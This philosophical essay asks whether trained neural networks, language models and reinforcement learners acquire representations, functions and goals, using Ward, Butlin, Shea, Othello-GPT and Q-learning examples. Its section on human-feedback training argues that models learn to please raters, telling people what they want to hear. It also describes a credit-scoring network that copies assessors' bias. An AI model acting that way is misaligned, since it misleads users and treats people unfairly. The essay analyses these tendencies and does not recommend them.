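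Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, replies that this reasoning would prove too much. Electrostatic forces are at work almost everywhere, including in the copying of DNA, but nobody concludes that molecular biology has nothing of its own to describe. Likewise, guns and brains both contain reliable correlations, but brains may put them to a special use. Rupert proposes that a detector is a mental representation if:

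1. it belongs to a system whose interacting parts produce intelligent behaviour, such as conversation or planning;
2. it contributes to this behaviour partly by tracking the things that the behaviour concerns; and
3. it does so through processes distinctive of cognition, such as adjusting the connections that led to an error.

For example, a woman may have an internal state that occurs when her acquaintance John is present. It helps her greet him and hand him what he asked to borrow last time, and it also helps explain why she says "Hi, John" to a stranger. Rupert makes a similar case for the cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. They help someone see a table, which she may then put a cup on or push against the door to keep out intruders. A firing pin has a much narrower range of uses.

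This answers the charge that all detectors are alike, but the answer depends largely on the system around the detector. A detector that only ever sets off one reflex is a harder case, though Ganson argues that even this kind can represent. Some predators instinctively avoid brightly coloured frogs, many of them poisonous. Suppose that 90 of every 100 such frogs in an area are poisonous, and then harmless mimics move in until only 50 in 100 are. The colours still cause the same state in the predator, and the state still causes the same retreat, but the retreat is now right only half the time. Ganson concludes that the information the state carries, and not just its place in the causal chain, explains how successful the predator is.

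But the tree seems to pass this test too. If the family moves its chairs to the other side of the house, the tree casts the same shade but no longer benefits anyone. Ganson treats the test only as evidence, and applies it to sensory states that selection has recruited for the information they carry. This restriction excludes the tree, but it takes for granted the kind of job that Ramsey wanted explained.

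*Representation Re-construed* argues that scientists call something a representation only if it is part of a thing they see as an organism, with goals and behaviour. A frog easily qualifies, a gun does not, and Herbert, a robot that wandered around a laboratory at MIT collecting soda cans, is a borderline case. This may well be how scientists use the word, but it doesn't help us decide whether any state inside an organism represents its goals, because it starts by attributing those goals to the whole organism.

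### The same outcome by different routes

Ward takes no position on whether detectors are representations, but argues that their counterparts on the output side, *triggers*, are not. A trigger is a state that reliably brings about one specific behaviour. A good account has to distinguish triggers from things that plainly have directive content, such as a blueprint or the painted footprints on the floor of an airport body scanner.

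Ward starts from what we gain by calling something a representation. In perceptual constancy, a state stays the same while the stimulus varies. Similarly, different behaviours may be needed to achieve the same outcome. Ward therefore proposes that a directive state represents an outcome if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to bringing about that outcome and could do so through different behaviours.

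"Specific" here means roughly that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. Parts of the cerebellum keep us balanced, and nobody could throw a ball without balance, but the states of those parts don't represent throwing because they aren't specific to it. The outcome can be narrow, like grasping a cup, or broad, like buying a train ticket, which a person can do at the ticket office, online or by paying the conductor. The state only has to be *able* to produce the outcome by different routes, so a brain state that has always produced the same kind of grasp still qualifies if it would produce a grasp with other fingers after an injury.

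Ward's main example is a state in the premotor cortex, a region that helps to prepare movements. When this state occurs, a monkey grasps the object in front of it, whatever position its hand starts from. Neural activity further along adjusts the grip if the object is slippery or has an awkward shape. The state therefore represents grasping. A motor neuron in the spinal cord, by contrast, can make a muscle contract only by releasing a chemical where the nerve meets the muscle. By Ward's test, it is a trigger and does not represent a command to contract. The heart also fails the test because it can circulate nutrients only by contracting and moving the blood.

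The Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine's speed steady, is a common example in debates about representation. Two weighted arms spin with the engine and rise as it speeds up, and a linkage then closes the steam valve. Most of the debate is about whether the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Ward asks instead whether it represents how far the valve should open, and argues that it does not, because the arms can move the valve only through the linkage.

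The length of the governor's linkage is a better candidate, however. A small change in the length makes a small change in the speed at which the engine settles, and a linkage of the same length opens the valve when the load grows and closes it when the load falls. The length therefore seems to meet both of Ward's conditions. One could accept this, since an engineer who adjusts the linkage has a speed in mind. But it would be awkward for Ward, who agrees with the philosopher Tim van Gelder that we have no good reason to find representations in the governor.

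The test gives sensible results for the robots looking for their chargers. In the simplest design, the low-battery signal sends the robot wandering, and the robot may arrive by many different paths. But no small change in the signal would send it somewhere else, so the signal's contribution isn't specific and the signal fails the test. In the design with a stored pattern, the pattern passes because changing it changes where the robot goes, and the robot will drive there from wherever it is.

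Ward admits that this standard would rule out many of the "motor commands" that neuroscientists report, because the structures involved can't produce flexible behaviour. Ward considers this a strength, arguing that scientists themselves are often unsure when to call brain activity a representation.

### Price, Butlin and Shea

Price proposed a different standard in a 2001 book, arguing that we should say a state represents a goal only if doing so helps explain why the behaviour it caused was appropriate. People raise an arm to greet a friend or to shade their eyes, so to explain why someone was right to do it, we have to mention the goal it served on that occasion. The movement of the blood always has the same function, so we can explain it without attributing a goal to the heart.

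Ward considers two readings of Price's requirement. If it is enough that the movement has different functions at different times, then even the simplest bacterium represents goals, because its whip-like tail takes it towards food at one moment and away from danger at another. Price may instead mean that the function also depends on which of several internal states caused the movement. For example, the same wing movements might take a bee to one patch of flowers in still air and to another in a wind, and what the movements are for depends on which dance the bee has followed. On this reading, Price requires several states that can cause the same behaviour. Ward agrees that bee dances represent locations, but requires instead that a single state can cause several behaviours.

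Price and Ward disagree about an animal whose navigation system only ever takes it back to its birthplace to mate. Price sees no need for the system to represent this goal, because its movements always have the same function. Ward thinks it could represent the goal if a single state made the animal swim when it was in water and fly when it was in the air. Such a state would help to explain how the animal gets home, but Ward's requirement of specificity gives Price some support. If no change in the state would take the animal anywhere else, it is hard to see how the state's contribution is specific to the birthplace. The goal might instead be built into the system as a whole, as it is in the robot that wanders until it reaches its charger.

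Butlin looks at the consumer, the part of the system that receives the representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his proposal as one about *active consumers*, in which one process generates the behaviour and a distinct process coordinates it with the surroundings. The kidneys' response to the hormone vasopressin lacks this separation. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the brain releases vasopressin and the kidneys reabsorb more water. The hormone's action is part of how the kidneys do this, so calling it a message to them adds nothing. An ant that runs towards an alarm chemical, by contrast, can also run for many other reasons, so it presumably has one mechanism for registering the chemical and another for running. Butlin suggests that an active consumer is sufficient for representation, and leaves open whether it is necessary.

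He considered and rejected a condition closer to Ward's, that the consumer be able to respond to the same representation in more than one way. A chemical makes silk trees fold their leaves at night. If a tree could also make a second chemical that blocked the first, the same signal would sometimes close the leaves and sometimes not, but the joints that move the leaves would be just as passive as before. This is a good objection to that condition but not to Ward's, which requires different behaviours that lead to the *same* outcome. The imaginary tree's leaves end up closed on one occasion and open on the other.

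Shea's theory is called *varitel semantics*, partly because it allows for a variety of relations between internal states and the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it characterises systems that use representations by three features:

1. They produce *robust* outcomes, which means that they produce the same outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions.
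2. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the organism's own survival has *stabilised* these outcomes. Design can take the place of stabilisation.
3. They produce the outcomes by means of internal components that correlate with features of the environment, share a structure with them, or stand in some other relation to them that the system can exploit.

The review *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea* illustrates stabilisation through survival with earthworms, whose burrowing makes the soil more suitable for earthworms.

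Robustness is a weaker requirement than Ward's test. If a plant closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, the closing isn't a robust outcome. If it also closes them when the light changes, the closing is robust, but only barely. The flowers may close in exactly the same way both times, and by Ward's test the state that closes them would then be a mere trigger. Some critics object that Shea's requirements are too weak. His three features also concern the whole system, so a system could have all of them without any one component that stands for its goal.

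### Does an instruction leave any choice?

Ward's proposal seems to conflict with a popular view about signals. In the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver acts on it. Suppose a lookout raises a red flag to warn fishermen. On this view, if the fishermen always respond by rowing ashore, the flag means something like *row ashore*. If they sometimes row ashore and sometimes drop anchor, depending on the tide, it means something like *a storm is coming*. The more tightly a signal is tied to one act, the more directive it is, whereas Ward says that a state tied to one behaviour has no directive content.

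Ward answers that these theorists assume the flag is a representation and ask what kind of content it has. Whether something is a representation is a separate question, and a tight link between a state and the response to it can't settle that. The blood responds in the same way to every heartbeat, so if a tight link were enough, each heartbeat would count as an order to the blood.

Ward also suggests that the tight link might be to an outcome rather than a movement. Ten bees following the same dance in ten different winds must fly in ten different ways to reach the same flowers, so the dance is closely tied to arriving there but only loosely tied to any particular way of flying. On this reading, the two views agree about the bees but still disagree about signals that produce a single fixed movement. If a frog's snap never varied, the signal that caused it would be as directive as possible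 in a signalling game, but Ward would call it a trigger.

### How many ways are there to contract a muscle?

Ward's test depends on counting behaviours, but it is unclear how to count them. A motor neuron meets its muscle at many junctions, and the muscle contracts if enough of them release a chemical signal. If there are 100 junctions and any 80 are sufficient, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ different sets of exactly 80 that would work. If each set is a different behaviour, the neuron has far more ways to contract a muscle than a person has to buy a train ticket. Similarly, pumping blood at 80 beats a minute and pumping it at 90 could count as different behaviours of the heart. Without some limit on how finely we divide behaviour, every trigger passes the test. Theories of perception have the same problem, since an object a millimetre farther away could count as a different stimulus.

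Ward sketches two replies without fully endorsing either. One is that the purpose of the explanation determines what counts as a different behaviour. Scientists rarely care which junctions released the chemical, so they would normally say that the neuron has only one way to contract the muscle. Ward acknowledges a drawback, which is that a state would then be a representation only relative to some purpose. This is a serious problem, because whether a monkey has a goal shouldn't depend on what the person watching it is studying.

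The other, more promising reply is that two behaviours are different only if the consumer treats them as different. A muscle presumably contracts in the same way whichever 80 junctions are active, while the areas that receive the premotor signal have to produce different finger movements for a pinch and for a whole-hand grip. But Ward grants that "treats as different" needs an explanation, and that the reply may be circular or raise a similar problem about how to divide up functions. It is also unclear what the heart's consumer would be.

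Ward's own examples suggest a better test, which is whether the behaviour varies *because* the circumstances require it. The monkey adjusts its grip because the object is slippery and would otherwise fall. The motor neuron doesn't switch from one set of junctions to another because the first set would have failed. This variation doesn't compensate for anything, however many sets we count. A heart that beats faster normally moves more blood, which is a different outcome rather than another way of achieving the same one.

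This test avoids the problem of counting, but it doesn't exclude the governor's linkage, since the valve opens because the load has grown. Simple regulators and creatures with goals may differ only in degree. The governor can make only one kind of adjustment, whereas someone who needs an ingredient for dinner can go to the shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden.

### From causes to functions

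Ward's test concerns what a state can cause. If an injury cuts the monkey's premotor state off from its hand, the state can no longer cause grasping by any route, so by Ward's test it seems no longer to represent grasping. But we would naturally say that the monkey is trying to grasp the object and failing. Simple causal theories of belief had a similar fault, because they left no room for mistakes.

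Ward points out that a teleosemantic version of the account would instead require the state to have the *function* of bringing about the outcome. Selection or learning favoured the monkey's premotor state because it led to grasping in many circumstances, through whatever movements each one required. The injury doesn't change that history, so on this version the state still represents grasping, and the monkey's failure is a failure to reach its goal. A motor neuron also has a function, but that function doesn't include getting the muscle to contract by different routes, so the neuron is still a trigger.

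The drawback of the functional version is that the duplicate from the swamp would not yet have any goals, even though she would pass the causal test as soon as she reached for the fridge door.

Requiring flexible behaviour also helps identify which of a state's effects is its goal. If the fridge is empty, the hungry woman will go to the shop. But if she eats and her gut fails to absorb the food, her desire for food does not lead her to look for another way to get nutrients into her blood. Her behaviour adjusts to make sure she eats, which is a reason to say that her goal is eating and not nourishment.

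## Do trained neural networks acquire indicator functions?

Daniel Dennett described a vending machine that goes into a state, Q, when somebody inserts an American quarter. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts the machine into Q, which is a mistake. Suppose the machine is shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin has the same size and weight as the quarter, and a café owner installs it because it accepts those coins. Going into Q is now correct for a quarter-balboa and a mistake for an American quarter or a slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

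Q seems never to have had a function of its own, only the one its designer gave it and the one the café owner gave it later. Dennett thought that human states are in much the same position, with natural selection as the designer. Dretske thought that learning can give a state a function of its own. In 1993 he ruled out genuine artificial intelligence because a builder's plans, not learning, would explain why a device's states cause what they do.

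Butlin observes that machine learning undercuts this argument. Engineers choose a neural network's layout and training method, but the strengths of its connections come from training. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an imaginary credit-scoring network, SmartCredit. With different training data, the same program could have learned to detect people's political affiliation or their favourite films. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a system's purpose might come from its designers' intentions, from whatever counts as survival for the system, or from the people and the machine taken together, but they don't choose between these. If training can also give functions to a network's parts, a pattern of activity could have a function that no designer knew about.

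### From photographs to labels

Consider a network that learns to label photographs of animals:

1. Before training, the connections have random strengths. A pattern of activity in one of the middle layers, C, happens to occur slightly more often with photographs of pandas than with others.
2. The network produces a label for a photograph, and the training program compares it with the label that a person gave.
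3. The program changes the connections slightly to reduce the error. Because C goes with pandas, its link to the label "panda" grows stronger.
4. After many photographs, C regularly produces that label. If a black-and-white dog sets it off, C misrepresents the dog as a panda.

This looks like the recruitment of the bird's pellet detector, and Butlin argues that networks trained in this way do meet Dretske's conditions. (He denies that they are agents, but for reasons that have to do with goals.)

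The mathematics supports the comparison. Let a be 1 when C occurs and 0 when it doesn't, let y be 1 when the human label is "panda" and 0 when it isn't, and let p be the probability that the network gives to "panda". With a common measure of error, each photograph changes the strength of C's link to the label by

η (y − p) a,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose that half the photographs show pandas, that C occurs with 60% of these and 40% of the others, and that p starts at 0.5. The average change is then

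η × (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.05η.

If a pattern occurred equally often with both kinds of photograph, its link would not change on average. So C's link grows because C correlates with pandas, even though C is wrong 40% of the time at this stage. Dretske's strict notion of indication is too strong here, as it was for the bird.

The bird's visual state stayed the same while its link to pecking grew, but training a network also changes the connections that produce C, which makes C a better sign of pandas. In the simplest case, these changes are proportional to the strength of C's link to the label. C therefore improves only once it has some influence on the output, and it gains more influence as it improves. This is close to Millikan's account, in which a producer and a consumer adapt to each other.

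### Is gradient descent selection?

The method in step 3 is called *gradient descent*. It calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the error, then changes every connection in the direction that reduces the error. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) regard this process as artificial selection and hold that a configuration of connections gets its function from its role in reducing error. They note that biological mutations are random while these changes are not, but think the difference doesn't matter. That seems right, because a heart doesn't get its function from the randomness of mutation, and the bird's learning didn't involve random mutation either.

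It is more worrying that gradient descent does not select from a population. Hearts that pumped well competed with hearts that pumped badly, but there is usually only one network, and the alternatives to it exist only in the calculation. Still, on Shea's account, learning from feedback is enough to create functions, and the panda network learned from feedback. If C's link had kept producing wrong labels, training on later photographs would have weakened it, so the link is as strong as it is partly because of the labels it helped to produce.

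Training doesn't give a function to everything in the network. Some connections may hardly affect the error, and training may leave them roughly at their random initial values. A pattern that depends on them could correlate with snow without having the function of indicating snow, just as the heart's thump has no function. A teleosemantic claim about a network therefore has to be about a particular state and what that state contributed during training.

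Even if C has a function, it may not be to indicate pandas. If nearly every panda in the photographs is sitting among bamboo, a pattern that tracks bamboo reduces the error almost as well. Cappelen and Dever imagine a stop-sign detector that tracks some structural property of the photographs, S, which people may be unable to grasp. A few pieces of coloured tape, or a layer of pixels too faint to see, can make such a detector fail to label a stop sign as one. Cappelen and Dever point out that calling this a misclassification assumes that the system was detecting stop signs in the first place.

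The detector's training history helps to justify that assumption, because its connections developed in response to photographs of stop signs. But what the detector has the function of indicating is still open to dispute, as it is in the case of the frog. Millikan's approach favours the stop sign, while Neander's favours whatever visible property the network responded to.

A third candidate is the label, because the formula for the change in C's link contains the label y and not the animal itself. If the labellers had called every red panda a panda, training would have favoured a state that covered both species. The credit-scoring network is a more serious case, because it learns to match the scores that human assessors gave past applicants. If those assessors underrated people from one neighbourhood, the network reduces its error by underrating them too. The bank assigns the network the function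 of tracking creditworthiness, but the function it acquires in training seems to be tracking the assessors' verdicts.

### Functions about the world or only about text

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. In this stage, called *pre-training*, the "label" is the word that came next. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such training cannot connect words to things. They imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers one of them itself. Its replies may look sensible, but "coconut" is only a signal to the octopus because it has never come across a coconut.

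Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a model's internal states can still be about coconuts. They draw on theories like those of Dretske, Millikan and Shea to set two conditions. A state must carry information about the thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet. People who deal with the world wrote the training text, so its patterns carry information about the world. The connection is indirect, but most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near any.

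*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that a model only inherits the structure that human contact with the world gave to the text, and that "inheritance is not possession". Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that this objection concerns how a state got its content, not whether it has any. A person's thoughts about uranium are also inherited in this sense. The comparison is imperfect because that person has seen and handled other things, while a model trained only on text has no direct contact with anything outside the text. This difference is a reason to examine the second condition more closely, but not to reject the first.

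Pre-training rewards only correct predictions of text, which poses a difficulty for the second condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that there are far more ways to describe the world than situations to describe. If a collection of text expresses each of 1,000 facts in fifty ways, a network could store 50,000 sentences separately, or form states that track the facts and use each state for all fifty sentences that express its fact. The second strategy needs far fewer connections, so training should favour it. They make this argument tentatively and expect it to hold only in limited domains.

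Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that learning to predict words does not by itself give a model functions that concern the world. A model trained on a highly sophisticated artificial language whose expressions referred to nothing would presumably become good at predicting that language too.

This shows that good prediction alone doesn't give a state the function of indicating something outside the text, but it leaves open whether training on real text can. No state could have improved prediction of the artificial language by tracking things outside the text, because they didn't shape its patterns as they do in real text. Tracking the world could be a state's function even if it is only a means to predicting words, just as the frog's detector has a function of its own although it is only a means to getting fed.

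A state's function depends on whether training favoured tracking the world or tracking what people write about it. Usually the two coincide, and then the training record doesn't show which one was favoured. When they differ, pre-training favours tracking the writing. If most authors repeat the myth that goldfish forget everything within seconds, a model that predicts the myth makes fewer errors than one that predicts the truth. This suggests that most functions acquired in pre-training concern what people write. There may be exceptions where the text follows the facts so closely that a state could hardly track one without the other.

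Grindrod's own solution is to look at the words a model produces rather than its internal states. A sentence from a chatbot can be meaningful because it belongs to a language that people already speak, whatever happens inside the model. This is a plausible account of the output, but it leaves open whether anything inside the model represents a coconut.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, instead considers shared structure, the relation on which Cummins based representation. The structure of a model's states certainly can correspond to the structure of things in the world. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that words for similar colours produced similar patterns of activity in three language models. The match with a standard map of perceived colour was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark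 found directions in the activity of other models that followed the order of historical events and the positions of places.

Like Millikan, Williams warns that such correspondences are too easy to find. They can give a state content only if the system exploits them in a way that explains its success at some task. A match with colours might also be a by-product of a match with the use of colour words, and the match with word use explains the model's behaviour more directly. Williams takes seriously the possibility that these models represent the world, but thinks the correspondences alone cannot establish it.

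Colour words suggest a way to investigate this. "Red" and "green" often occur together, as in talk of traffic lights or Christmas, but the colours look very different. It would be better evidence that a pattern in a model is about colours if the pattern kept red and green far apart and the model's answers about which paints would match depended on it.

### What human feedback adds

After pre-training, companies usually train a model further on people's judgements of its answers. In the standard method, the model gives several answers to each question, and people rank them for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second network scores highly.

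Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as the clearest source of functions that concern the world. Whether an answer is true depends on how things are, so if training keeps certain states because they lead to true answers, those states have the function of tracking the relevant facts. The model doesn't have to be accurate for its states to have this function, just as a prey animal's predator detector can give false alarms and still have the function of detecting predators.

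Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure could determine whether a model's states have content, when pre-training produces most of what makes the models impressive. But a model's states need not get their content from the training that makes the model impressive. A small amount of training can give a function to a state that already exists, as happened with the bird. In 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière added that this later training had become increasingly central to what the models can do.

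A more serious problem is that the raters reward what they believe, not what is true. Suppose they rate answers to 100 questions and are right about 95 of them. Each answer they accept earns +1 and each one they reject earns −1. A model whose answers follow the truth earns

95 − 5 = 90,

while one whose answers follow the raters' beliefs earns 100. On most questions the two kinds of answer are the same, but wherever they differ, training favours agreeing with the raters. Goldstein and Levinstein put it bluntly in an early version of their paper, writing that models learn "to tell people what they want to hear".

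So the company assigns the model the function of telling the truth, but the function it acquires may be closer to pleasing the raters. Better-informed raters would narrow the gap. Some tasks don't need raters. If a model is rewarded only when the program it writes runs correctly, plausible wording won't help. There is a much stronger case that a state kept by such training is about what the program does.

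### Is the network using the state?

All of this assumes that researchers can find these states. The usual method is *probing*, in which they train a second, simpler network to read some fact from the first network's activity. A successful probe shows that the activity carries information about the fact, but not that the first network uses that information.

The best-known test case is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal moves without being told the rules or that there was a board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the network's activity, with an error rate of only 1.7%, or about one wrong square per board. But the network may have merely stored the list of moves, and the probe may have learned enough about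 Othello to compute the board from it.

To rule this out, the researchers changed the part of the network's activity that the probe had read as the colour of a certain square, and left the list of moves alone. The network's predictions changed to suit the altered board, even when no legal series of moves could produce that board, so the network cannot simply have been recalling games. It was evidently using the pattern that the probe had found.

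Nanda and colleagues later found that the network sorts squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty", according to whose turn it is, rather than by "black" and "white". Editing this information also changes the predicted moves. The finding makes sense on a theory like Millikan's, because the rest of the network has to work out which moves are legal for the player whose turn it is, and these categories are more useful for that than the colours are. It also supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that the contents of a network's states may not match the concepts people would expect.

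However, editing a finished network shows only a state's causal-role function, whereas its etiological function depends on what it did during training. Nobody can go back and observe how a frog's states acquired their functions, but engineers can save copies of a network at many stages of training. If disabling the board pattern at an early stage increased the error, and the connections that use the pattern then grew stronger, that would be fairly direct evidence of recruitment.

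Othello also makes it unusually easy to connect the network's states with the world. The list of moves determines the position completely, so a state that follows the moves correctly gives the position with probability one, as Dretske's strict definition requires. In ordinary text, by contrast, the sentence "It is raining in Paris" can appear whether or not it is raining there. However, Goldstein and Levinstein mention research from 2024 suggesting that the Othello network gets from the board to its moves by thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. This doesn't show that the network makes no use of the board pattern.

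Recent results give reason not to rely on correlation alone. Huh and colleagues found that as networks get larger and better, they increasingly treat the same inputs as similar, even when one network handles pictures and the other text. They took this as a sign that the networks are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that a match between two networks doesn't determine what the states of either one represent. To determine that, one needs to know what the states do for the rest of the system.

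Landau and Keren also report a 2026 study in which Gröger and colleagues proved that larger networks offer more opportunities for chance correlations. Once they controlled for this, many of the earlier signs of agreement disappeared, though some agreement at a more local level remained. For example, if one in a hundred unrelated patterns passes a correlation test by luck, a search through 1,000 patterns will find about ten that pass, and a search through 100,000 will find about 1,000. None of these patterns has the function of indicating anything, however well it correlates.

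### Copies and new jobs

Companies normally train a model once and then run many copies of it, so nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using a copy that was not itself trained. If Dretske's theory requires each individual to have done its own learning, none of these copies has states whose content explains the copy's behavior. That is hard to accept, because a model would then lose its contents when moved to another computer.

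Each connection in a copy of a trained network has its strength because training gave the original connection that strength, whereas Swampman resembles Davidson only by accident. A heart likewise has its function because it descends from hearts that pumped, even though it took no part in their evolution. A network would resemble Swampman if a random number generator happened to give it the same connections as a trained one. On an etiological theory, that network's states would have no functions until it began to learn from feedback.

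Retraining can change C's function. Suppose that C responds to black patches on white fur. Engineers often save effort on a new task by keeping most of a network fixed and training only new output links. Suppose they do this with photographs of farm animals, where C's activity correlates with Friesian cows, and training links C to the label "cow". This is recruitment in its purest form, since C already existed and only its influence has changed. A panda would now set off C by mistake, as a cow would have before retraining. The vending machine's errors switched in the same way, but here learning has changed something inside the network. The switch need not happen at a precise moment, because each photograph strengthens the new link only a little.

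Suppose a farmer installs the network without retraining it and reads "panda" as "cow". The network is then wrong about every cow by the function that training gave C, but right by the function that the farmer has lent it. These verdicts don't conflict, because they concern different functions. Q, by contrast, had only borrowed functions, so once the vending machine was in Panama, Q had no remaining function by which it was wrong about a quarter-balboa.

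A prompt can also give a language model a new task without changing any connections. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples that matched names for shades of red with numerical colour codes, and it could then give suitable codes for blues. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as a kind of learning that lasts only as long as the task. But nothing strengthens or weakens a pattern of activity according to how the answer turns out. It seems better to say that pre-training gave the model a mechanism for fitting its answers to examples, and that the temporary patterns get their functions from that mechanism, just as an octopus's new camouflage gets its function from the mechanism that produces it.

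A similar question arises when engineers connect a language model to a robot. In the SayCan system, a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps and a separate controller carries them out. The model learns nothing from the robot's successes and failures, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that having a body adds nothing to what its states represent. One could object that the engineers may have picked this model because the robot did well with it, much as the café owner picked the vending machine. But a choice among eight models carries only three bits of information (2³ = 8), far too little to fit thousands of internal states to the robot's surroundings. In other systems, such as RT-2, engineers train the language model further on examples of robots carrying out instructions, which can change individual connections according to whether they help the robot pick up the right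 cup.

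## When does an artificial agent represent a goal, and which goal?

A network that labels photographs may have a state with the function of indicating pandas, but it would be odd to say that the network is trying to achieve anything. Butlin argues that this is because it learned from correct answers, which only gives functions to a system's parts. He argues that learning from rewards can give the whole system a goal.

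### Learning from answers and learning from consequences

The photograph-labelling network learned by *supervised learning*, in which the training program supplies the correct output for each input. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, learned the same way. Its answer to one photograph had no effect on which photograph came next.

Reinforcement learning differs on both points. DQN, a system from 2015, learned to play Atari video games about as well as people. It received the pixels on the screen, chose a joystick movement, and received the new screen and any change in the score. Nobody told it which movement would have been correct. Its choices also affected what it received next, so a movement that scored nothing could be the only way to reach a part of the game with points to win.

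On Butlin's *instrumental view*, a system is an agent if and only if:

1. a process involving learning has led it to match at least some of its outputs to its inputs; and
2. this process is sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, and has the function of promoting a certain kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode of interaction.

AlexNet meets only the first condition. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best also meets only the first, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation the system faces next. A program that finds the best route on a map supplied by its programmer isn't an agent either, because it learns nothing.

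On Butlin's view, whether a system is an agent depends on how it came to act as it does, so an agent is still an agent after engineers stop its training. A harder case is a copycat network, trained by supervised learning to reproduce the recorded moves of a trained DQN. Butlin denies that the copycat is an agent, because its own learning was never sensitive to what the moves led to. This is consistent with a historical theory of function. But if the original formed plans, the easiest way to reproduce its moves might be to form the same plans. The copycat would then have states that stand for outcomes without having a goal in Butlin's sense. Butlin also says that his account isn't meant to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. A system may therefore have a goal without representing it, or the reverse.

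The same argument applies to language models. In pre-training, a model's guess about the next word doesn't affect the text that follows, so Butlin concluded in 2022 that models with no other training are not agents. To become an agent, a model would need training in which its outputs affected its later inputs, and a way of evaluating whole sequences of outputs. Later training on people's judgements seems to provide both. The model writes an answer word by word, each word becomes part of the input for the next, and the score applies to the complete answer.

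### Passing credit backwards

DQN uses a method called *Q-learning*. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it calculates an error:

R + γQ(s', a') − Q(s, a).

R is the reward just received, Q(s', a') is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. The system then adjusts the old estimate to remove part of the error.

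Suppose that a simulated mouse starts in a hall. Opening a door earns nothing, but there is cheese behind it, and eating the cheese earns 10 and ends the episode. Let γ be 0.9, let the estimate move by half the error each time, and let every estimate start at zero. On the first trip, the error for opening the door is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its value stays at zero. The error for eating the cheese is 10 − 0 = 10, so its value rises to 5. On the second trip, the error for opening the door is

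0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5,

and its value rises to 2.25, although opening the door has still never earned anything.

| After trip | Value of opening the door | Value of eating the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

With more trips the two values approach 9 and 10. Now suppose there is also a crumb in the hall, which earns 3 and ends the episode, and that the mouse has already learned its value. If the mouse picked the action with the highest value, it would still choose the crumb after two trips, since 3 is more than 2.25, but after three trips it would open the door. It would do so because of what opening the door leads to, which is the instrumental behaviour Butlin has in mind.

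### A number that serves a goal

Whether the 4.5 represents the cheese is a separate question. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, hold that such values are representations. They are replying to philosophers who think that someone can chase and grasp a swirling leaf without representing it, and that a representation is a state that describes how things are. Rusanen and colleagues think that a value stands for the expected outcome of an action, and that we should judge it by the reward it brings, not by whether it is true.

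That contrast seems too sharp. The learning rule compares each estimate with what actually happens, so an estimate can be right or wrong. After three trips the value of opening the door is only half what it should be, yet the mouse chooses correctly because 4.5 is more than 3. Learning makes all the values more accurate, even though the choice depends only on which is highest. This is another reason to read such numbers as descriptions, as with the rat's scores for pressing a lever and for grooming.

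They also describe very little, since every number in the table would be the same if water worth 10 had been behind the door instead of cheese. The 4.5 specifies the amount of reward to expect but not its source, so it serves the goal of getting the cheese without identifying that goal. It would fail Ward's test for the same reason, since once the mouse has chosen the door, raising the number slightly doesn't make the mouse more likely to end up in any particular place.

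In reinforcement learning, the "environment" is a formally specified set of situations, which Rusanen and colleagues call synthetic. They hold that the system's predictions represent this environment and not real hands and leaves. They grant that a robot hand can succeed only if the synthetic environment corresponds well enough to the real one, for example in the leaf's size and distance. On an account like Millikan's, a state gets its content from a correspondence that explains past success, so a robot's predictions could still be about the real leaf.

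### Stored values, models and goals given as input

The difference between serving a goal and representing one shows up when the goal loses its value. Suppose the mouse has finished learning, so opening the door is worth 9, and someone replaces the cheese with worthless plastic. On the first trip, the value of eating falls to 5, but the value of opening the door doesn't change, because the mouse updated it before reaching the plastic. Over the next three trips, the door's value falls to 6.75, 4.5 and 2.81, so the mouse comes to prefer the crumb only after four wasted trips.

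An agent that plans with a model can change course sooner. Butlin describes an algorithm, R-Max, which keeps one table of the situations that follow each action and another of the reward to expect in each situation. Before acting, it works through every sequence of actions up to a certain length and starts the one with the highest expected reward. If a mouse that planned this way replaced the reward table's entry for the cheese after one unrewarded visit, it would choose the crumb on the next trip. If someone changed the entry before that visit, the mouse would never open the door.

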